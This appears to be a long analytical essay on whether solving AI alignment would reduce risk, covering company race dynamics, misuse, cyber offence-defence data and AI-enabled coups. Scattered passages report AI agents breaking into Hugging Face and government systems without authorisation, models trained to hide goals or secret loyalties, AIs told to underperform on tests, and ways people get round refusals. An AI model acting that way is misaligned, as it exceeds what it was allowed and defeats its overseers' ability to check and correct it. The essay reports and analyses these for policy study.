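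But when OpenAI announced these rules in April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Once a rival has released something dangerous, each company that follows can also reason, perhaps correctly, that its own release adds little to the total risk.

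*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, recounts that the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor quotes one executive's explanation that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

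The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls this a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

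The argument matches the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which only the winner's safety level matters, so a careful team that loses has prevented nothing. It is also convenient for a company that makes money by not pausing, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much the company was moved by the argument and how much by profit. The record does show that expected competition was enough to weaken a promise before any rival's recklessness had tested it.

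Conditional promises can also help. Anthropic has said it will try to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If its main rivals made a matching promise, none of them would fall behind by keeping it. For this to work, each company would need a way to see what the others do.

Customers can also pressure companies to stop refusing certain uses of their models. In early 2026 the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute over the limits Anthropic sets, and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), though OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns. The episode shows how quickly a competitor can replace a company that refuses. But the dispute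 was about what a customer may do with an AI, not whether the AI obeys, so it bears more on the choice of alignment target than on the use of alignment methods.

### Slowing down together

If competition is the problem, the obvious remedy is an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between teams, merging them, or agreeing on precautions that no team would take by itself. Many people in the industry now want something similar. Fortune (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, signed a statement in July, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary.

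In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was considering a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The next week chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

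Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint pause on new models can look much like that to a paying customer. The lawsuit is only an allegation, and public statements in favour of slowing down are very different from a secret deal. But even a weak case could make companies nervous about the private, detailed talks that a real agreement would need. Governments could solve this problem by imposing the rules themselves, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals.

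On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It has four points. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies promised strong internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess them, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Trump called the commitment "morally binding" and promised to appoint someone to oversee it.

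Critics pointed to the commitment's vague language, and the companies had already taken or promised some of the measures. None of the steps that Rugaber and colleagues describe limits how much risk a company may take or penalises one that breaks its promises. In the race models' terms, the commitment changes neither the prize nor the enmity. Earlier that day Trump had promised not to limit AI development, and he also said he saw little reason to cooperate much with China while the United States was ahead.

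The auditors might still matter. Information about capabilities speeds up the race in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but information about precautions could slow it, because a company that can see its rivals being careful has less reason to be careless. Independent auditors could supply the confidence that Anthropic's conditional promise requires if they applied the same standard to every company and published their findings, rather than reporting privately to each company's board.

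### Models that were useful, and models held back

Some evidence goes against the race models' assumption that safety always slows a developer down. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models on people's judgements of which answers were better. People preferred answers from a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest model, this training took less than 2% of the computing power used to build GPT-3. It lowered scores on some standard language tests, but the researchers found a way to recover much of the loss. On the whole the training was a commercial advantage, since customers would pay more for a model that tried to do what they asked.

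Companies have a commercial reason to supply a good deal of intent alignment, because it is close to what customers want from any product. This is a strong point against the simplest version of the competition case. But customers mostly notice how a model behaves in ordinary use. They would hardly notice whether it behaves equally well in a rare situation where it could seize control of something important, so a developer in a hurry would be tempted to skimp on that part of the work.

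Precautions against misuse are different because they are meant to refuse some customers. In early September 2026, before its planned IPO, Anthropic updated its newest models to address complaints about cost and about a model that refused legitimate requests too often, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Refusing fewer legitimate requests may simply be an improvement. But a company can see every complaint about a refusal, while the attacks that refusals prevent do not appear in its sales figures.

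Companies have also accepted delays. In June 2026 OpenAI agreed to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to customers whom the US government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI's AI agents later broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

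In August OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of hacking risks. When it announced the wider release in September, it limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Later that month it again paused training of its most advanced models, after its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions set OpenAI back somewhat, and not all of its rivals followed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its own report. Still, a company that cared only about winning would not have paused. If companies accept delays when nobody has a reliable method, they should be more willing to accept a modest disadvantage to use one once it exists.

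There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this. OpenAI was short of computing power in September and had stopped taking new subscribers for its most expensive plan, so slowing down may have been easier than usual. The break-ins were also public and embarrassing, so the company had its own reasons to prevent another. A flaw that stays hidden until an AI has great power would give no such warning.

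The pauses were also short. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* notes that Jakub Pachocki's essay calling for voluntary slowdowns appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

The pauses are also the condition under which risk compensation works. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A company that holds performance back for safety is far from the technical limit, so each new safeguard lets it build something more powerful. This may be reasonable if the company aims to keep its risk below a fixed level. But a better safety method would then mostly speed up progress, and total risk would fall only if the company also lowered that level.

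*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November 2026 and based on more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

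These employees were worried because no safe method exists, and none of them described a company that had one and skipped it. Their fears are therefore only indirect evidence of what companies would do if a safe method existed. Withholding a model from the public is also less of a sacrifice than it seems, because the company can still use the model for its own research. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

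### The cost that would decide it

Whether competition would leave a safe method unused depends on how far the method sets a developer back compared with how far the leader is ahead. Both can be measured in months. A developer could build the same system twice with the same budget, once with the safe method and once without, and record how much longer the safe version took to reach the same performance. It would also have to count the extra cost of running the safe version and the legitimate tasks it refused. Doing this with the largest models would be very expensive, but developers could do it with smaller ones and check whether the setback grows with model size.

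In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the product of enmity and the delay that full safety would cause. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and enmity is at its maximum of 1. The leader would fully adopt a method that delayed it by two months, but would take only half of the available precautions if the delay were six months. If the two leading companies were a week apart, neither would fully use a method that caused even a month's delay. Measuring the delay alone would therefore not settle whether companies would use safe methods.

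Ouyang and colleagues measured the cost of turning an unhelpful model into a helpful one, a step companies took because it was profitable. Nobody has published a comparable cost for making a model that already satisfies customers behave well in rare, high-stakes situations that customers never see. That cost needs measuring, because if the second step also turned out to cost nothing, commercial competition would give companies little reason to skip it, and the danger would come mainly from developers who were careless or hostile for other reasons.

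Researchers could test for risk compensation separately. An independent body could run the same tests for unauthorised behaviour on every new model and track the results after a safety method becomes cheaper. If the rate of bad behaviour drops and stays down while companies continue to compete, they are keeping the safety benefit. If the rate returns to its old level as they release more capable models, they are trading that benefit for capability, and the risk is higher than before because the same failure rate is more dangerous in a more capable model.

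If a safe method delayed developers by several months, its use would depend on laws or agreements that imposed the same delay on every serious competitor. Those rules would have to bind governments as well as companies, since a government in a race has the same reason to hurry and no higher authority to make it stop.

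## The case that people would misuse AI that obeys them

If every developer used a reliable alignment method, AI systems would stop going rogue, but some of the people giving them orders would still want to do harm. Grey and Segerie call this danger misuse in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Some philosophers think alignment could make it worse, because an obedient AI is far more useful than an unpredictable one to people who want to do harm.

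### Why a harmful plan needs a dependable AI

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, present a dilemma about AGI. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal, while an aligned AGI would give enormous power to whoever it served. They doubt that anyone deserves to be trusted with that much power.

The second half of the dilemma is that better alignment makes harmful plans more practical. Suppose a group wants to use an AGI to bring down a government. The AGI has to carry out hundreds of steps, keep them secret and change course when told to. A misaligned AGI might do a great deal of damage, but the group couldn't count on it to do the damage they wanted.

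Earlier versions of this argument treated its conclusion as true by definition, since an aligned AI does whatever its operators want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree. An AI aligned to one group's goals gives no weight to outsiders, so nothing limits the harm they might suffer. But if the AI is aligned to the interests of everyone who matters morally, it leaves no one out. Whether progress on alignment raises the risk of misuse therefore depends on which methods researchers develop and who gets to use them.

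Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned well enough not to attempt a takeover, but not well enough to follow a long criminal plan. Another might obey well enough to help with one catastrophic attack and still be liable to turn on everybody. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish an AI whose goals match its controller's today from one whose goals change along with its controller's. The first may drift into misalignment, while the second is less likely to but is more useful to a criminal, whose plans also change.

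### Methods that help the wrong people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at three existing techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI used to make GPT-3 more helpful, trains a model on people's judgements. Constitutional AI replaces most of those judgements with ones from another AI that follows written principles. Representation engineering directly strengthens or weakens patterns in the model's internal activity that are linked to traits such as honesty.

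The first two techniques aim to make a model helpful, honest and harmless. Training a model to be helpful and honest improves its answers to dangerous questions as well as ordinary ones, and only the harmlessness training counteracts this. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" concedes that its method also makes it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering can make a model more dishonest as easily as more honest.

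The access someone needs depends on the technique they want to exploit. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to talk it out of its rules. Retraining it requires access to its parameters or to a service that lets customers adjust the model, and changing its internal activity requires access to the parameters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and they examined only a few techniques in a young field. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, which might be worth pursuing even if it always made misuse easier.

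Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some safety work could avoid the trade-off between preventing AI takeover and preventing misuse. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets strange or hostile inputs, and it does not give anyone a new way to steer the model. Control methods limit the harm an AI can do even if it is misaligned, and developers could combine them with information about who is using which system. An AI with a limited goal, such as arranging a pleasant evening, has less reason to seize power than one told to maximise pleasure everywhere, and limiting its goals gives its user no extra control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a research programme, "worst-case AI safety", to look for methods that prevent takeover without giving people fine control over AI behaviour.

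Customers pay for fine control, so if a company had one method that prevented takeover and another that also made the AI do exactly what it was told, it would probably sell the second. Once alignment is solved in the sense assumed here, somebody already has that control.

### An AI that refuses

A developer can align an AI to rules that make it refuse harmful requests. Companies already try to do this, and an AGI that sincerely wanted to prevent misuse would be far harder to trick than today's models. This is a good answer to the misuse argument when a careful developer keeps control of the system. How much of the danger it removes depends on whether users can get around the rules, whether someone steals the model, and whether developers publish its weights.

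Users have found ways around the refusals of every major model, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung did not foresee a solution. Solving alignment would help a lot, since most of these tricks make a model drop a rule its developer wanted it to keep. But people could still deceive an aligned AI, for example by claiming to be a vaccine researcher or by splitting a harmful project into innocent-looking questions and putting them to several AI services. An AI that helped them would be making an honest mistake, which intent alignment allows.

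Anyone who obtains a model's parameters can retrain it, and a small amount of training can undo a refusal. Solved alignment might make this worse, because a thief can make a stolen copy obey with the same method the developer used to make the AI refuse. A developer could try to build an AI that resists retraining, but then nobody could correct its mistakes. Safety researchers have usually wanted AI systems to accept correction, and an AI that accepts it from its developer may also accept it from whoever has taken the developer's place.

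People don't need to steal an open-weight model to misuse it, because its trained parameters are public and anyone can run and alter it. In late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China and trailed the best closed models by some months. The gap was wider for hacking, where the strongest models weren't on general sale. From spring 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview beat the strongest public American and Chinese models by a wide margin in independent tests of finding and exploiting software flaws.

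So a refusal by the best closed model only delays people, perhaps by less than a year, until they can get similar help from an open-weight model that doesn't refuse reliably. Banning open-weight models would lengthen the delay, but independent researchers use these models to study safety, and keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make it easier for a small group to seize power.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

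The possible harm from misuse depends on what technology makes possible. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks people have avoided one through luck rather than care. An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that in advance. He argues that if a bomb had needed only glass, metal and a battery, no government could have kept the secret for long, and many cities would have been destroyed.

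Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if it badly harmed them too.

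Bostrom describes several kinds of vulnerability, two of which bear on misuse. In one, mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people could cause it. In the other, governments gain a strong reason to attack, for example because whoever strikes first would escape retaliation.

The first kind involves a trade-off between how easy an attack is and how much damage it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

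The expected number of successful attacks each year is N × q × s, where N is the number of people able to carry out such an attack, q is the share of them who try each year, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 experts have the ability, one in a million of them tries each year, and every attempt works. That gives 0.03 attacks a year, or about a 3% chance of an attack in any year. If AI gave the same ability to 30 million people, there would be 30 attacks a year. If AI systems refused 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, the figure would fall back to 0.03. One freely available model that never refused would return it to 30. The example assumes that knowledge is the only obstacle, which isn't true of biological weapons at present.

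Bostrom leaves open whether his hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a response to an early version, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making mass destruction steadily easier and warned against relying too much on governance. Either position could hold even if alignment were solved, because the technologies Bostrom worries about are dangerous when they work as intended.

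### Software: more flaws, more fixes, more attacks

The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attacking or defending easier. AI helps both sides, so the balance can differ between fields. In software, a defender can search a program for flaws before any attacker sees it, and one good fix can protect every user who installs it. But an attacker needs only one flaw that defenders have missed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that attackers can also use unreliable tools, while a hospital or power company has to know that a tool works before relying on it.

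The 2026 data on software flaws are unusually good because companies and researchers log publicly disclosed flaws in a common international system. *100.000 CVEs* (KIberblick, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, gives the yearly totals. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, from the security firm VulnCheck, checks flaws against evidence of real attacks. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports a separate and much narrower count by Google.

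| Measure | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws recorded | 48,150 in the whole year | 100,222 by 13 November | KIberblick |
| Newly attacked flaws as a share of flaws recorded, first half of the year | 1.9% | 1.4% | VulnCheck |
| Flaws attacked each month, Google's count | 10.5 | 18 (January to August) | Woollacott |
| Of these, flaws attacked before the maker knew of them | 8 | 11 (January to August) | Woollacott |

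A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the surge in discoveries of software flaws to AI. Attackers use only a small share of these flaws, but when the total doubles, the number they use can rise even if the share falls. In Google's count, attacked flaws rose by about 70%. Most of the increase came from flaws that were already public, which went from two or three a month to seven. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's analysts suspect attackers are using AI to study published fixes and then attack people who haven't installed them. If so, publishing more fixes also gives attackers more information about flaws they can exploit.

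AI has probably also helped attackers exploit previously unknown flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified criminals who planned to use a tool for exploiting one such flaw on a large scale, and it believes the tool was developed with AI. This was the first such case the group had found. Other early evidence is less alarming, since attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 flaws that VulnCheck lists as found with AI tools.

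Mosk's study of Project Glasswing is the best test so far of what AI does for defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a dozen organisations, most of them large American technology firms, early access to Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk compared firms that had access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers used within a month fell by about two thirds. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, moved much of their effort to other companies' software, so some of the benefit probably reached firms without access.

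The number of attacked flaws at the firms with access didn't change, though. The share of flaws attacked would have fallen even if AI had done nothing to stop attackers, because the extra discoveries raised the total. Mosk reads the sharp fall in flaws attacked before disclosure as a sign that defenders were finding them first. That may be right, but it is safer to conclude that these firms fixed many more flaws without suffering more attacks. Mosk also couldn't observe whether users installed the fixes, and Google's figures suggest that the problem is at that stage.

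Volunteer projects had a harder time. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that its models had found over 29,000 possible flaws in important software in six months, but its staff had been able to check only about 6,000 by hand. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Some reports were also wrong or unimportant, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports.

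KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objects that part of this criticism rests on a misreading of Anthropic's figures, and that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. Even so, in the least-funded part of the software world, people are clearly finding flaws faster than they can check and repair them. AI can't yet take over the repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to repair six serious flaws under many conditions. The models rarely produced a complete fix that left the program otherwise unchanged, and some of their fixes hid the problem without removing it.

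An unrepaired flaw becomes more dangerous when open-weight models get good enough to find it. Those models trail the best models by months, and defenders have that time to work through the backlog of flaws. Large firms with their own engineers used that time well in 2026. Small organisations with old systems and few staff are in a much weaker position, and *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) makes the same point about countries that can't get the best models because of price or another state's export rules.

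Direct contests between AI attackers and AI defenders don't show a clear winner. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) describes 23 of them, in which defenders repaired 54% of the flaws and attackers got an initial foothold through 28%. When the researchers required defenders to keep the system running and block every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI will help attackers more than defenders, because current defences are poor at predicting how attacks will happen.

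### Biology: the uncertain help to novices

A software company can recover from an attack and fix the flaw afterwards, but a single engineered pandemic could be the catastrophe. A long period without an attack is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Early assessments found that language models gave would-be attackers little help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies, one by the research organisation RAND and one by OpenAI, that compared groups with only internet access to groups that also had a language model. Neither study found a significant difference in how workable the groups' plans for a biological attack were. Both tested plans, not laboratory work, and used models that are now far out of date.

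In 2025, AI companies became more concerned that their models could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, especially Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, as evidence that newer models were beginning to give useful help. Anthropic released that model with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. Anthropic did this as a precaution and had not established that novices could succeed.

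Most people who might want AI's help making a biological weapon still lack the laboratory skill and equipment. The need for these gives governments places to intervene that software lacks. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories and limiting DNA manufacture to a few closely monitored suppliers. These measures would work whether or not an AI refused to help, and they would matter more as refusals became easier to avoid. Robots capable of skilled laboratory work would weaken them.

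### War

A government at war can train its own AI, require a domestic company to supply one without the usual restrictions, or turn to another supplier, as the US Defense Department did after its dispute with Anthropic, all without having to trick an AI into helping. Aligning military AI to the law wouldn't prevent its use in war, because the law of war permits a great deal of killing.

Bostrom's second kind of vulnerability is the main concern here. If an obedient AI could disable a rival's defences in one surprise attack, a government might strike mostly because it feared that the rival would strike first. AI could also help governments do harm in small, deniable steps that never clearly amount to war. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention a milder version of this fear, in which armies adopt autonomous weapons because they expect their opponents to.

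Alignment would prevent some wartime disasters, such as a weapon failing to stop when ordered. But commanders hesitate to use weapons they can't trust, so alignment would also remove a reason for restraint. This is another case of risk compensation, and in war the added risk often falls on people who didn't choose it.

### Whether defence keeps pace

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) gives a mathematical condition for keeping the number of attacks on software from growing without limit. In one version of its model, attackers' activity must grow more slowly than both the rate at which flaws are discovered and the rate at which defenders repair them, so speeding up only one of the two isn't enough. In a worked example, AI makes repairs faster, discovery becomes the bottleneck, and the expected number of attacks grows without limit. The Glasswing backlog looks like the opposite case, with repairs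 as the bottleneck.

The share of flaws that attackers use is a poor measure of progress. Better measures would be the number of successful attacks, counted separately for rich and poor organisations, and how long users take to install a fix compared with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw. If attacks on organisations outside Glasswing don't rise in the months after an open-weight model matches Mythos Preview at hacking, the delay was long enough for those organisations.

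In biology, researchers could repeat the same trial with each new generation of models, asking novices to do harmless laboratory tasks with and without AI. Health agencies could measure how long it takes to protect most people after detecting a new disease. If novices using AI were improving and that time wasn't falling, defence would be falling behind the threat, even if nobody had yet attempted an attack.

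## The case that a small group could seize power

A president, a general or the head of an AI company could use an obedient AI to take over a country. They might already command such an AI, whereas terrorists and criminals would first have to get hold of one. If the country taken over led the world in AI, its new rulers might go on to dominate the others. This could be a catastrophe even if nobody died, because most people might permanently lose their say over the future.

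### Why rulers have needed supporters

Nobody has ever ruled a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers to put down revolts, officials to collect taxes and police to arrest opponents, and any of them can refuse an order or join a rival. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues built selectorate theory, a general account of government, on this fact. The selectorate is everyone who could help choose the ruler or keep them in office. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs. In a democracy it may be about half of the voters, and in a dictatorship a few hundred generals, officials and business owners.

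A ruler who depends on a small coalition can buy its loyalty with private rewards, such as contracts and houses. A ruler who needs the support of millions can't give each person much, so it is cheaper to provide things they all share, such as roads, schools and safe streets.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what loyalty costs. Suppose a ruler has revenue R each year and spends x of it on the winning coalition, whose members expect to be around for ten years. A rival promises them the whole of the first year's revenue if they switch sides. After that the rival will choose a new coalition, and each of them has only a chance w of being in it, where w is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. Staying loyal is worth 10x to the group, and switching is worth R + 9wx. The ruler keeps them by spending

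x = R / (10 − 9w).

A leader who needs the support of half the selectorate has to spend about 18% of revenue. A dictator who needs only 1,000 supporters out of 100,000 candidates, or 1%, spends about 10%. The dictator can spend less because a new ruler could easily replace these supporters. But however small the required share gets, the dictator in this example still has to spend a tenth of revenue, because a rival can always make one very large offer.

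AI soldiers and officials aligned to a ruler would remove the need to keep human ones loyal. Nobody could bribe the AIs, and they wouldn't desert if ordered to fire on a crowd.

Aligned AI would also free dictators from a trade-off between competence and loyalty. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that a dictator's most capable subordinates are also the best placed to mount a coup. Dictators therefore tend to appoint loyal mediocrities, and their governments make bad decisions. AI can watch officials, for example by flagging a change in someone's spending or meetings, without relying on informants who have interests of their own. It can also replace the officials.

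Surveillance alone would not be enough. In *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, the political scientist Lian (2026) points out that a regime still needs people to act on what its cameras record, and that they can shirk, defect or disobey. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) describes a tradeoff in any system for spotting dissidents, between missing real threats and punishing harmless people, which creates new enemies. If 1,000 people in a country of 50 million were plotting against the government, a system that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 950 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. A stricter setting might flag only 5,000 innocent people but miss half of the plotters.

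Solving alignment would not do much to help a small group foresee opposition, because even an obedient AI can't be sure what people are planning. But it would end the group's reliance on police and soldiers once machines could do their work. Robots are therefore more important to this case than surveillance cameras.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could let a few people take over even an established democracy. All three assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

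The first is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. Forethought imagines a crisis in which an army hurries to replace its soldiers with robots, and the head of state insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, including orders that amount to a coup. This could happen even if the head of state had no plan for a coup when the army bought the robots.

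The second is hidden loyalty. An AI could appear to serve the army or the public while really serving one person. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals until a chosen moment, though the models' deceptions are still crude. Today the head of an AI company would struggle to plant a hidden loyalty in an important model, because many engineers would have to help and any of them could reveal it. Once AI does the engineers' work, the head could give the order without anyone else knowing. That AI could then build the same loyalty into later models, including the ones that design weapons. By the time an army inspected the finished weapons, the loyalty might have been in place for years.

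The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI, which could be dangerous even if no army or ministry had automated anything. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. As models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to let fewer people use them, but a chief executive or a president may be able to demand an exemption. Rising costs could also leave only one or two developers, or a government could merge developers into a single project for security. People with exclusive access could also tell the AI to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

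Solving alignment removes none of these dangers. Open loyalty to one leader is a choice of alignment target, and a reliable alignment method makes an AI pursue a bad target more effectively. Hidden loyalty is the same choice, but concealed. It could last only if outsiders could not check whom an AI was aligned to. Inspectors would need to see the model's internal workings, its training data and the code that trained it. They would also need AI tools not far behind the company's own, and somebody with the power to act on what they found. Exclusive access depends on who may use an AI, whatever its goals are.

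Forethought thinks a coup would be possible even if alignment were not solved, since plotters might use an AI that only seemed loyal and then lose power to it.

### How a lead of months could grow

How far a small group can get ahead of everyone else depends partly on how fast AI progresses. The leading American AI companies have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) argues that they may not stay this close through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. A lead of a few months would then amount to much more progress.

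Suppose two companies are three months apart, and AI makes research ten times as fast once it can replace human researchers. By the time the second company reaches that point, the leading company has made progress that would have taken 30 months at the old speed. If research became 100 times as fast, that progress would have taken 25 years.

Cotra worries that nobody else's AI would then be good enough to defend against the leader's. If Anthropic were the leader, governments might have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude. If the company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, every copy working in a government agency would be a double agent. The company could also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

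The argument depends heavily on speed, as Cotra acknowledges. In the example, the second company is only three months behind by the calendar, so the leader has three months to make its advantage last. If progress slowed as AI approached some limit, the followers would catch up. They might also copy or steal the leader's work. Three months would be plenty of time to break into computer networks but very little time to build an army, unless robots already ran the factories.

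### From a lead to a coup

Most coups have needed only a small part of the army. More than 200 succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with just a few battalions, because the rest of the armed forces stood aside. Forethought describes four ways to use military AI to seize power.

| Method | Who could try it | What they would need | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving orders to AI forces that put one person first | A head of state or senior officer | An army that has widely deployed autonomous weapons | Dividing command of those weapons among several people |
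| Activating a hidden loyalty | Most likely the head of an AI company | The same, plus inspectors who missed the loyalty | Inspections during development; weapons designed with AI from several companies |
| Hacking AI forces | Anyone with far better hacking AI than the defenders | The same, plus weapons that share security flaws | Using the best hacking AI to find and fix flaws first |
| Secretly building new forces | A head of state or the head of an AI company | Exclusive access to AI that designs weapons, and robots to make them | Government oversight of weapons development |

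A leader could also use AI in more familiar ways. Governments rarely use many of their legal powers because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a president enforce neglected laws only against opponents. Coups tend to succeed when they look certain to succeed. Forethought imagines officers who all take advice from the same AI system, which plotters hack to tell everyone at once that the rest of the army supports the coup.

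These scenarios are illustrations, and some need technology that doesn't exist. The last one needs the least new technology, since armies already use AI for advice, and it could happen without autonomous weapons. How much of that advice comes from one supplier is therefore worth watching now.

### How likely it is

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter on 26 November, gives one of the few numerical estimates of this risk. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment has been solved, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

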